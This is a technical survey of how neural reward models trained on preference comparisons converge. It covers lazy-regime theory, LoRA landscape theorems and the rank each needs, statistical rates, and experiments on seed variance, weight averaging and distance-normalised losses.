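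Because of the factor 1/m, a wide network satisfies the stated bound before any training. This factor limits the gradient of the reward to a length of at most 1/√m at any weights. The squared gradient of the log-likelihood is then at most 4/((1 − γ)²m), where γ < 1 is the factor that discounts later rewards. For a wide network, this is smaller than the theorem's error term, which is of order 1/√m. The usual lazy-regime factor of 1/√m would avoid this problem. The claim of near-concavity also covers all weights, but the linear approximation holds only near the initial weights, and the algorithm does not keep the reward's weights there.

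Given a single demonstration, the method outscored four alternatives on three of four simulated robot control tasks. The reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so this result supports the algorithm but not the theory of very wide networks.

For comparisons, the same argument would be simpler because the likelihood does not depend on a policy, but it would again rely on the lazy regime and its width conditions. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) claims global convergence for neural rewards when the policy being trained also generates the responses for new comparisons. The proof relies on assumptions like those usual in bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another, and does not establish that a neural network's preference loss has no spurious minima.

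### Statistical rates for deep reward models

Statistical theory asks how good the best fit is and largely leaves open how training finds it. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, define their estimator as the exact maximiser of the likelihood over a class of ReLU networks and declare optimisation out of scope. They assume that the generating reward r\* is bounded and has smoothness β, which is roughly the number of its bounded derivatives. With d input dimensions and N comparisons, the squared error of the fitted reward is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

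N^(−β/(d + 2β)).

The bound also grows as the connectivity of the comparison graph falls.

Regret, the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted score, depends on how clear the preferences are. Under the margin condition of Luo and colleagues, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a rival with probability at most ½ + t is no larger than a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)). A larger α therefore means fewer near-ties. They prove that, under this condition, regret is at most of the order of the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α).

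A simpler argument gives a better exponent. The regret on a prompt is at most √2 times the length of the vector of score errors, so the exponent is at least ½ even without a margin condition, rather than the paper's ⅓. Treating prompts with small and large regret separately improves the exponent to 1/(2 − α). For β = 2 and d = 10, without a margin condition, halving the regret bound takes about 2 million times as much data with the paper's exponent and about 16,000 times as much with the better one. Both factors fall to 128 as α approaches 1.

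The theorem's networks are also hard to reconcile with a theory of training. For β = 2, d = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, the formulas give about a million neurons per layer and 40,000 layers. The width that Verma and colleagues require grows with up to the 21st power of the number of layers, so their lazy-regime result is not a practical way to train such a network.

In simulations with about 16,000 comparisons, Luo and colleagues trained much smaller networks, with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Networks of many sizes came close to the lowest regret, but the largest did worse. Luo and colleagues attribute the worse results to estimation error, but a failure of optimisation could also raise regret, and the two cannot be told apart from regret alone.

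Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make the role of the optimiser explicit. They study networks that score fixed embeddings of prompts and responses, and they call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the global minimum. They require instead that the expected difference between the achieved training loss and the lowest possible one be at most of order φₙL log²n, where n is the number of comparisons, L is the depth and φₙ is of order

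n^(−(1 + α)β/((1 + α)β + d)).

A truncated measure of the error in the predicted probabilities is then of the same order. Here α describes how rarely true preference probabilities are close to 0 or 1, whereas in the margin condition it concerns probabilities near ½.

The permitted optimisation error shrinks as the dataset grows, so a network stuck in a minimum whose loss exceeds the global minimum by a fixed amount can meet the requirement on a small dataset but not on a sufficiently large one. Accurate probabilities do not ensure accurate rewards. Sun and colleagues convert an error in probability into an error in the reward gap by dividing by p(1 − p), which multiplies the error by 4 at a probability p of ½ and by about 101 at 0.99.

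### What is known about the landscape of neural reward models

No published theorem appears to show that the loss of a neural reward model trained on comparisons has only strict saddles and global minima. According to *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023), Liu showed a partial result in 2021 for convex losses in general. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a differentiable local minimum is global within its activation region, which is a set of weights for which the same neurons are active on each training input. The loss may still be lower in another region.

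A reward model's scalar head is linear, so the preference loss is convex in the head's weights. At every critical point of the whole network, those weights therefore minimise the loss for the current features in the last hidden layer. A spurious minimum can arise only if the layers below the head produce poor features.

If every comparison has one binary label and there is no weight decay or label smoothing, those features must also fail to separate the training data, because no finite head minimises the loss on separable data. With 4,096 features, some head can rank up to 4,096 pairs correctly, whatever their labels, if the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent. With that many pairs or fewer, critical points can therefore exist only where the differences are linearly dependent.

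This does not prove that gradient descent succeeds. The weights could grow without limit while the loss levels off above its lowest possible value, and on larger datasets the features may not separate the comparisons. A convergence theorem for practical reward models would have to show that training the lower layers improves the features enough, starting from pretrained weights and at a realistic width.

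## Fine-tuning a pretrained reward model with low-rank adapters

Developers usually start reward-model training from a pretrained language model rather than random weights, and many adjust the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ of size m × n and adds a trainable product UVᵀ, where U and V each have only r columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank r = 16, the two factors have about 131,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training a reward model with LoRA is closer to matrix factorisation than training the networks of the previous section, because LoRA trains a product of two matrices.

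### Reward gaps that are linear in the product

Write s(x, y; W) for the score, to keep r for the rank. If the update δ = UVᵀ is small, the score is approximately

s(x, y; W₀ + δ) ≈ s(x, y; W₀) + ⟨G(x, y), δ⟩,

where G(x, y) contains the derivatives of the score with respect to the entries of W at W₀. This is the linear approximation of the lazy regime, applied to pretrained weights instead of random ones. Subtracting the two scores in comparison i gives the reward gap

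Δᵢ = Δᵢ⁰ + ⟨Dᵢ, UVᵀ⟩, with Dᵢ = G(x, y⁺) − G(x, y⁻),

where Δᵢ⁰ is the gap before fine-tuning. The preference loss is therefore convex in the product UVᵀ, and only the factorisation makes it non-convex. The earlier proofs still do not apply, because they need measurements that represent all low-rank matrices evenly, and nothing guarantees this for gradient differences from a pretrained network.

LoRA normally starts with random Gaussian entries in one factor and zeros in the other, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. This also avoids the saddle at the origin, where both factors are zero and gradient descent would never move. In the two-weight example from the first section, the gradient with respect to b is −¼ at a = 1 and b = 0, so b grows from the first step.

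### The theorem for linearised networks

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, prove a guarantee that does not require evenly spread measurements. They consider a network with K outputs, N training examples and a convex loss, and they assume that the linear approximation holds. Let Q be the matrix U stacked on top of V. They study the loss

L(UVᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) + ⟨P, QQᵀ⟩,

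where λ ≥ 0 is the strength of weight decay and P is a perturbation, a matrix without negative eigenvalues that may be arbitrarily small. Suppose that full fine-tuning with the corresponding penalty has a global minimum and that

r(r + 1)/2 > KN.

Then, for almost every P, every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle (a critical point with a direction of negative curvature), so there are no spurious local minima.

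The first step of the proof uses the same argument as Zhang's 2022 result on extra rank. Because the loss is convex in QQᵀ, a critical point Q with linearly dependent columns and no negative curvature is a global minimum.

The second step shows that the columns of Q are almost always linearly dependent at a critical point. Setting the gradient to zero gives MQ = 0, where M is the sum of P (up to a constant factor), λ times the identity, and a weighted sum of KN fixed matrices built from the network's gradients. If the r columns of Q were independent, M would map r independent vectors to zero. Because M is symmetric, this would impose r(r + 1)/2 separate conditions, but the weighted sum has only KN adjustable weights. If there are more conditions than weights, a solution exists only for a set of perturbations P with zero volume.

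The theorem does not cover the ordinary LoRA loss, because P = 0 could belong to this exceptional set. A developer could add a small random P to obtain the guarantee. If P has norm below ε, the unperturbed loss then exceeds its minimum by at most 2ε times the nuclear norm of the best update.

### How many comparisons a given rank covers

A reward model's preference loss depends on the weights only through N reward gaps. The same proof therefore works if we replace each example's gradient with the difference Dᵢ and set K = 1. The condition becomes r(r + 1)/2 > N.

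| LoRA rank | Most comparisons covered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 35 |
| 16 | 135 |
| 64 | 2,079 |
| 256 | 32,895 |
| 447 | 100,127 |

A dataset of 100,000 comparisons thus needs rank 447, regardless of the model's size or how many of its weight matrices have adapters. The example reward-model configuration in the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, has rank 8.

The count can be lower if annotators rank several responses to the same prompt. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, but the gradient differences for these pairs span at most eight dimensions, because each is a difference between two of the same nine gradients. The proof depends only on these dimensions, so about 100,000 comparisons from 2,778 such rankings need rank 211 instead of 447.

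The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and experience suggests that much lower ranks often work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs similarly to full fine-tuning in a regime that covers most post-training. The landscape at those ranks may still have spurious minima that training avoids.

### Weight decay and the missing minimum

The theorem assumes that a global minimum exists, but the preference loss has none when the comparisons are separable. They probably are separable here. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has far more entries than a typical dataset has comparisons, so if the matrices Dᵢ are linearly independent, some update ranks every training pair correctly, whatever the labels.

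Any positive weight decay restores the minimum. The smallest value of the penalty (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all factorisations of a given update is λ times the update's nuclear norm. For a single comparison with an initial gap of zero, the smallest penalty that produces a gap Δ is λΔ/‖D‖, where ‖D‖ is the largest singular value of D. The best-fitting gap is then log((‖D‖ − λ)/λ), as under label smoothing with ε = λ/‖D‖. If λ is at least ‖D‖/2, the best fit leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

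The guarantee is empty if weight decay is so strong that the best update is zero. Jang and colleagues also bound the expected loss on new data, for a prescribed weight decay λ. With K = 1, a 5 per cent failure probability and a very small perturbation, this λ is about 14.9R/√N, where R bounds the length of each Dᵢ. If the initial gaps are close to zero, the gradient of the preference loss at the pretrained weights has length at most about R/2. The prescribed λ is larger than this for N up to about 890, so the best update is zero. For ranks below 42, the guarantee covers at most 860 comparisons, so the two theorems together guarantee only that training returns the pretrained reward.

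### Experiments with linearised networks

Jang and colleagues tested the landscape theorem on a linearised version of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They used six text classification tasks with 32 examples and two labels each, so KN = 64 and rank 11 is sufficient. With two labels, the loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so K = 1 and rank 8 is also sufficient. All runs converged to the same training loss as full fine-tuning. The same happened with an image model and a speech model.

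However, training converged more slowly at lower ranks, and full fine-tuning converged faster than LoRA. Jang and colleagues suggest that low rank creates plateaus or saddles that slow gradient descent. For a reward model trained in a single pass, slow convergence may matter as much as a spurious minimum. The experiments trained the linear approximation itself, so they do not test whether it describes ordinary fine-tuning.

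### Landscapes without the linear approximation

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, drop the linear approximation and make assumptions about the loss L of full fine-tuning instead:

- with a nuclear-norm penalty equivalent to weight decay, it has a global minimum X\* of rank r\*, and the LoRA rank r is at least r\*;
- for every update X of rank at most r within a given distance of X\*, ⟨∇L(X) − ∇L(X\*), X − X\*⟩ ≥ α‖X − X\*‖² for some α > 0;
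- the curvature along certain directions in which the factors can move X is at most β.

Their theorem covers critical points in this region that have no negative curvature. If β/α is below 2, which they call the special regime, all such points are global minima. If the ratio is 2 or more, the generic regime, such a point may be spurious. In that case the update has full rank r, its smallest singular value is at least 2α/β times its r\*-th, and it lies away from X\*. A failed run should therefore be recognisable by an update of high rank and large norm, which is what they mean by saying that LoRA "fails loudly".

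They give two reasons why such failures should be rare. First, training starts from an update of zero, while spurious minima lie further out. With weight decay, the global minimum X\* has nuclear norm at most L(0)/λ, so it cannot be arbitrarily far from the start. Second, weight decay favours low-rank updates. For deep linear networks, an earlier theorem shows that noisy training can jump from a high-rank critical point to a lower-rank one but not back.

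The second reason has weaker support for real networks. Kim and colleagues prove that if training converges, the resulting update is close to a matrix of limited rank. But with a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.01 and a relative error of 0.1, their bound on this rank is about 59 million, far more than the number of rows in any weight matrix.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Rank-8 LoRA reached a solution of low rank and small norm when it started from a zero update. When it started from large random factors, it became stuck at a solution with high rank, large norm and poor test accuracy. Smaller random factors did not lead to this failure. The low-rank assumption depended on weight decay. Full fine-tuning produced updates of rank up to 749 without weight decay, 107 with weight decay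 of λ = 0.001 and 3 with λ = 0.01.

Estimates of the curvature constants from 1,000 random samples gave a ratio β/α of 8.0 at rank 8, 18.7 at rank 16 and 321 at rank 32. At rank 64, α was negative and the theorem did not apply. Random sampling can miss the flattest and steepest directions, so the true ratios may be higher. A high ratio also makes failures harder to detect. At rank 8, the smallest singular value of a spurious solution must be at least a quarter of the r\*-th, but at rank 32 it may be as little as 0.6 per cent.

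The condition α > 0 is hard to satisfy for a linearised reward model. If we fix a factor U whose columns span the column space of X\*, the other factor V still has nr free entries. With fewer than nr comparisons, some change to V leaves every reward gap unchanged, so α is zero. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, Kim and colleagues' theorem therefore requires at least 65,536 comparisons, whereas Jang and colleagues' earlier theorem covers at most 135. Kim and colleagues present the earlier theorem as a case of their own, arguing that the perturbation brings the loss into the special regime, but the perturbation is linear in QQᵀ and adds no curvature.

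### Whether more rank helps

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, extend the guarantee to higher curvature ratios. For one adapted matrix, and again without linearisation, they exclude spurious minima if

r/r\* > (β/α − 1)²,

where α and β now bound the curvature along the line from each candidate update to the best one. The required rank is four times that in Zhang's 2022 theorem for symmetric matrices.

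Kim and colleagues' estimates suggest that raising the rank may not satisfy this condition. Even for a target of rank 1, a ratio of 8.0 requires a rank above 49. The ratio measured at rank 16 requires a rank above 313, and the ratio measured at rank 32 requires one above 102,000. These figures are only a rough guide because the two papers define the constants differently, but the required rank grows much faster than the rank used.

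Better data can improve the ratio instead. For a reward model, the curvature of the preference loss along an update H is the average over comparisons of

σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))(first-order change in Δ)² − (1 − σ(Δ))(second-order change in Δ).

The first term is small when the model already ranks the pair confidently or when H hardly affects the gap. The second term is zero in a linearised network but can make the curvature negative in a real one. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend varied examples on which the model is not already certain. In their experiments with MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, a balanced selection of examples generally gave higher accuracy than a concentrated one of the same size. The advantage shrank as rank increased.

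Raising the adapter rank from 4 to 256 lowered the validation loss from 0.850 to 0.775 on MNLI, but only from 1.230 to 1.224 on an image task. These results do not isolate the effect of the optimisation landscape, because a higher-rank adapter can also represent better updates.

No rank rules out spurious minima for every non-linear network. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* that for any rank of at least 2 and any positive weight decay, some smooth loss has a spurious minimum at U = V = 0. Near this point, the update UVᵀ and the weight-decay penalty are both second order in the factors. If the largest singular value of the loss gradient is below the weight-decay coefficient λ, the penalty outweighs any gain from a small update. Zero is then the best update if the loss is convex, but a non-convex loss may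 have a much better one further away.

They also prove, without linearising the network, that after a small generic perturbation every critical point has dependent columns if the rank is high enough. But without convexity, such a point need not be a global minimum. The rank threshold also exceeds the size of the weight matrix once the training data span all the matrix's input directions.

### Does fine-tuning stay near the linear regime?

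The theorem of Jang and colleagues is relevant to practice only if fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation. They rely on 2023 experiments by Malladi and co-authors, who found that it did for many, but not all, language tasks when the model answered a prompt using its existing output layer. A reward model replaces that layer with a new scalar head, so these results may not apply to it.

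The new head poses a particular difficulty because the gradient of the score with respect to the lower layers is proportional to the head's weights, so every G(x, y) changes as the head learns. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a reward model whose adapter and full scoring layer train together. A developer could first train the head on frozen features and then freeze it, as Nguyen-Chi and colleagues did with a classifier, so that the approximation starts from a useful head.

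Some measurements suggest that the linear approximation is accurate. In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA moved the weights of Llama models by less than 0.2 per cent of the length of the full weight vector. The approximation error was below 1 per cent for models with up to 34 billion parameters, and they used gradients at the pretrained weights to predict the loss after fine-tuning to within 5 per cent. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors between 0.007 and 0.018 for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

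However, Li and colleagues measure the error relative to the model's output, not to the change that fine-tuning causes. If two responses score 10.0 and 9.9, a 1 per cent error in either score is about as large as the gap between them. The errors may partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but these experiments do not measure that.

Other results show clear departures from linearity. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa-base with its linearised counterpart. On SST-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions was 0.54 without regularisation. The divergence would be this large if the fine-tuned model were certain of a label to which the linearised model gave a probability of 58 per cent. A strong penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights reduced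 the divergence to 0.32 but lowered accuracy from 91.6 to 89.3 per cent. Weaker penalties preserved accuracy but did not consistently reduce the divergence.

The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on the size of the updates. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026), it predicted the effect of an update on a 4-billion-parameter model well at step sizes up to 0.01 but failed at 0.1. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to stop producing text that followed certain rules in a hierarchy. The linearised model began to change as early as the real one for the lowest-level rules, but later than the real one for higher-level rules. If preferences depend on similarly abstract properties of a response, the linear theory may miss part of what a reward model learns.

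*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives indirect evidence in the same direction. It derives a learning rate from the requirement that LoRA changes the network's features by a stable, non-vanishing amount. In one common set-up, this implies halving the learning rate when the rank is quadrupled, which matches the best rates found in experiments.

Linearity is thus a reasonable approximation for some short runs with small updates, but not for fine-tuning in general. None of these experiments measures linearity in the reward gaps of a model trained on comparisons.

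### The lowest training loss and accuracy on new comparisons

These landscape theorems all concern the lowest training loss, usually including weight decay. In the linear approximation, many updates can produce the same training gaps but different scores for new responses. The training method can affect which solution a developer gets. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices whose singular value decompositions have very different structures.

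The rank that guarantees a benign landscape may be too high for good predictions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports training a text-embedding model with the preference loss on 750 comparisons. Accuracy on new data was 67.6 per cent at rank 4, peaked at 68.7 per cent at rank 16 and fell to 63.8 per cent at rank 64. By the count above, 750 comparisons require rank 39, so the condition holds at rank 64, which gave the worst result, but not at rank 16, which gave the best. The test used one random seed and only 46 training steps. The researchers attribute the decline to higher-rank adapters overwriting useful pretrained structure that 750 comparisons are too few to constrain.

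## What happens when reward models are trained in practice

The most direct test for spurious minima would compare the training loss a reward model reaches with the lowest loss its network can achieve. No published study appears to have done this for a neural reward model. Existing experiments measure how closely repeated runs agree, how accurate models are when their weights lie between those of two trained models, which comparisons change the weights most, and how the loss changes near the final weights.

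### Repeated runs reach similar accuracy

If training often ended in spurious minima of different depths, repeated runs would differ in quality, as they did in Safran and Shamir's small ReLU networks. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

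On comparisons of summaries, mean validation accuracy was 65.8, 69.3 and 71.4 per cent for the three sizes, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 points. On comparisons of helpful answers, it was 66.7, 68.5 and 69.2 per cent, with similarly small standard deviations. The spread was also small for a newer, larger model. *Patterning in Practice* reports that five runs of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model averaged 77.4 per cent accuracy on RewardBench 2, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

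These figures are evidence against occasional severe failures. If one run in five had stopped at a solution five points less accurate, the standard deviation would be about 2 points. The figures do not rule out a spurious minimum that every run reaches, or several minima of about the same accuracy. Accuracy also does not measure the size of the reward gaps.

Accuracy rose with model size in both tasks, and one even larger T5 model reached 79.5 per cent on summaries. Wider networks may have fewer bad minima, but larger pretrained models also supply better features, and validation accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

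### Equal accuracy, different choices

Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can still score different responses highest. Eisenstein and colleagues had both models in a pair score the same 16 responses to a prompt. The table shows how often the two models scored the same response highest. If they picked at random, they would agree about 6 per cent of the time.

| Parameters | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
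|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Models that share their pretraining agree more often, but they agree less as size increases. The arbitrary shift in each prompt's scores does not affect these choices.

Many of the disagreements are probably over responses of similar quality. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher than a random summary on average. The improvement was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining, so at least three quarters of the gain remained under other models' scores. Disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues used one of the reward models for reinforcement learning, which moves the policy's responses away from those in the training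 comparisons.

This pattern could arise from flat directions in the loss, along which the scores of new responses change while those of the training responses hardly do. It could also arise from separate minima of similar quality, but an experiment rules out that explanation in a simpler setting. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scalar heads on one frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, so each head had only 2,048 trainable weights. The preference loss is convex in these weights, so it has no spurious minima, yet the heads' scores differed by more than a constant shift. Flat or nearly flat directions, unfinished training and randomness in the optimiser can therefore produce disagreement without spurious minima.

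Some errors recur across runs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and another against their average. With three of the five, and with the average, the share of answers containing lists rose to roughly half, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. A tendency shared by separately pretrained models is unlikely to come from an unlucky local minimum in one run. Averaging helps with errors that differ between models. When reward models were used to choose the best of 64 summaries, averaging models with different pretraining seeds raised the win rate against the initial policy from 85.3 to 90 per cent, while averaging models with different fine-tuning seeds raised it only to 87.3 per cent.

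### Straight paths between reward models

Two runs can end at different weights and still lie in the same valley of the loss. To test this, researchers evaluate models on the straight line

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t between 0 and 1,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two trained models. If performance does not dip along the line, the models are linearly connected. For fine-tuned language models in general, *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that a curved path sometimes works better than a straight one.

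In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied the test to reward models. They fine-tuned PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model, for 10,000 steps on summary comparisons labelled by a larger model. The two runs in each pair differed in data order, learning rate (10⁻⁴ or 4 × 10⁻⁵) or starting checkpoint. Along every path, accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other policies stayed between roughly 75.8 and 76.5 per cent, and was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoints' accuracies.

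The loss can have a barrier along a path even when accuracy stays high. In the two-weight example from the first section, the straight line between the minima at (1.05, 1.05) and (−1.05, −1.05) passes through the saddle at the origin. The reward gap along this line is 1.10(1 − 2t)², which is positive except at the midpoint, so the model ranks the pair correctly almost everywhere. The loss still rises from 0.56 to 0.69 and falls again. Ramé and colleagues report accuracy, not loss, along their paths, so their result makes separate valleys less likely but does not rule them out.

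There is also a simple reason to expect connected models. If the network stays close to its linear approximation, averaging weights is the same as averaging scores, and the convexity of the preference loss gives

L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂).

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) argues that once a neural network's gradients stop changing during training, averaging the weights of two runs gives nearly the same model as averaging their predictions. There can then be no barrier of higher loss between the runs. When two reward models have no such barrier between them, that is evidence that fine-tuning was partly linear, at least over the distance between them.

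In a second experiment, Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels and again trained two models. The model made by averaging their weights reproduced the swapped labels less often than an ensemble that averaged their scores, and it was more accurate on new summaries. If the models' scores were linear in their weights, the two methods would give identical results, so the experiment shows that the models were not completely linear.

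They explain the difference with a simplified two-layer model, in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p, whereas averaging the weights gives p², because both layers must have learned it. With weight averaging, a feature that 90 per cent of runs learn therefore counts 81 times as much as an equally strong one that 10 per cent learn, compared with 9 times with score averaging. Weight averaging thus suppresses what single runs memorise. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model, as judged by the AI system that had labelled the data.

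These results depend on shared pretraining. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks trained from scratch are not linearly connected, even if they start from the same random weights. They also trained the scalar head on frozen features before fine-tuning the rest, to keep the runs close together. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining disagreed most, but no one appears to have tested the path between such models.

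Wider networks may help in that case. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that sufficiently wide, independently trained classifiers can be linearly connected without first matching their neurons, if the scale of the merged model's outputs is corrected. Without this correction, averaging can preserve the classifiers' rankings but distort their confidence, much as in the two-weight example. That distortion would matter for a reward model if reinforcement learning used its scores directly.

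### The gradient depends on the distance between responses

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the factor 1 − σ(Δ) in the gradient as implicit hard-example mining. But Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of an update also depends on a second factor.

Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the network's final-layer representations of the chosen and rejected responses. With a linear head, the reward gap is Δ = w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where w contains the head's weights. The gradient formula from the first section then gives −(1 − σ(Δ))(h⁺ − h⁻) for the head, and the length of this gradient is

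(1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

The size of the gradient is the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), multiplied by the representation distance, ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. A small step of size η widens the pair's own reward gap by η(1 − σ(Δ))‖h⁺ − h⁻‖². Distance is squared here, so it affects the gap more strongly than it affects the gradient.

For example, suppose one pair contains a correct piece of code and a nearly identical faulty one. Their representations are 0.1 apart, and the model misranks them with a gap of −0.1. Another pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer. Their representations are 5 apart, and the model ranks them correctly with a gap of 2. The gradient lengths are 0.05 and 0.60, so the correctly ranked pair has about 11 times as much influence on the head. For the same step size, its own gap grows nearly 570 times as fast.

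Misranking similar responses is the practical counterpart of their small kernel values in the lazy regime. For a linear head on frozen features, this error is not a spurious minimum, and training would eventually correct it if the features allow it. But the misranked pair contributes to the loss mainly along a direction with little curvature, so a single pass over the data may end before the model has learned the distinction.

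For the layers below the head, Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the gradient. They assume that the sensitivities of h⁺ and h⁻ to the lower-layer weights differ by at most a constant times ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. This assumption can fail, for example with a one-dimensional representation h = φ·x, where φ = (1, 1) and the two responses have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both representations equal 1, so the gradient for the head is zero. But the gradient for φ has length |w|/√2, where w is the head's weight, so if w is nonzero, a gradient descent step can still separate the two responses' representations.

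Xie and colleagues nevertheless found a strong effect across the whole network. Among pairs with nearly equal reward gaps, the gradient grew steadily with representation distance. Of the four categories in RewardBench (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), reasoning had the pairs with the smallest distances and gradients.

### Correcting for distance

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies the loss on each pair by

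μ/(‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The optimiser treats this weight as a constant when it computes gradients. The gradient for the head then has a length of about μ(1 − σ(Δ)), which no longer depends on the distance. The effect of a step on the pair's own gap still does, but in the example above the ratio falls from nearly 570 to about 11.

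The experiments compared NormBT with the ordinary preference loss for two base models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, with the three other categories averaged.

| Base model and dataset | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Other categories, ordinary loss | Other categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
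| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 84.7 | 83.8 |

Most of the improvement is in reasoning, as expected from the analysis. Among pairs that only one of the two Gemma models ranked correctly, Xie and colleagues also found that NormBT's advantage was greatest at small distances. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, NormBT raised average accuracy from 30.1 to 34.2 per cent. It also chose better responses in best-of-N selection, as scored by a larger reward model.

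The size of the gain is less certain, because the tables list one figure per setting with no spread over seeds. In the first setting, changing only the update rate of μ moved the overall average between 72.5 and 73.6 per cent, a range nearly as large as the 1.3-point gain from NormBT. Without the running average, accuracy on reasoning fell to 65.0 per cent, ten points lower than with the ordinary loss. Removing it changes the overall scale of the loss as distances drift during training, so the result suggests these models are sensitive to the effective learning rate.

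Other common remedies do not address the imbalance between pairs. Clipping large gradients raised accuracy on reasoning from 75.4 to 78.0 per cent, but normalising the final representations lowered it to 73.2 and label smoothing to 72.3. Label smoothing reduces the push to separate every pair, including those whose gradients are already small. Adding NormBT to label smoothing raised accuracy to 81.0 per cent.

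### Twelve thousand small reward models

Large language models are too expensive to retrain under thousands of conditions. Sun and colleagues, whose theory of reward networks on fixed embeddings appeared above, therefore trained small models on such embeddings. They varied:

- the language model that generated the responses (three base models, each with and without supervised fine-tuning);
- the dataset (helpfulness or harmlessness);
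- the method of choosing responses for comparison (three methods);
- the quality of the labels (six levels) and their number (5,000 to 40,000);
- the reward model (three types) and the random seed (five).

All combinations would make 12,960 runs. An existing reward model, called the golden reward model, supplied the labels. It labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the positive gap between the two responses' scores. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the error rate fell from 38 to 5 per cent. To evaluate a trained model, Sun and colleagues used it to select the best of 500 responses, then scored that response with the golden model.

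The first comparison was between the Bradley–Terry loss, which fits reward gaps, and the loss of a plain classifier, which treats each response separately and predicts whether it was chosen. The classifier's loss for a pair is −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If both scores start at zero, the two losses have the same initial gradient, so the two methods begin in the same direction and diverge only later.

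The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry models and lost less performance as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers also improved more consistently as the number of labels grew. There were two kinds of classifier: a neural network, like the Bradley–Terry model, and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another rather than adjusting network weights by gradient descent.

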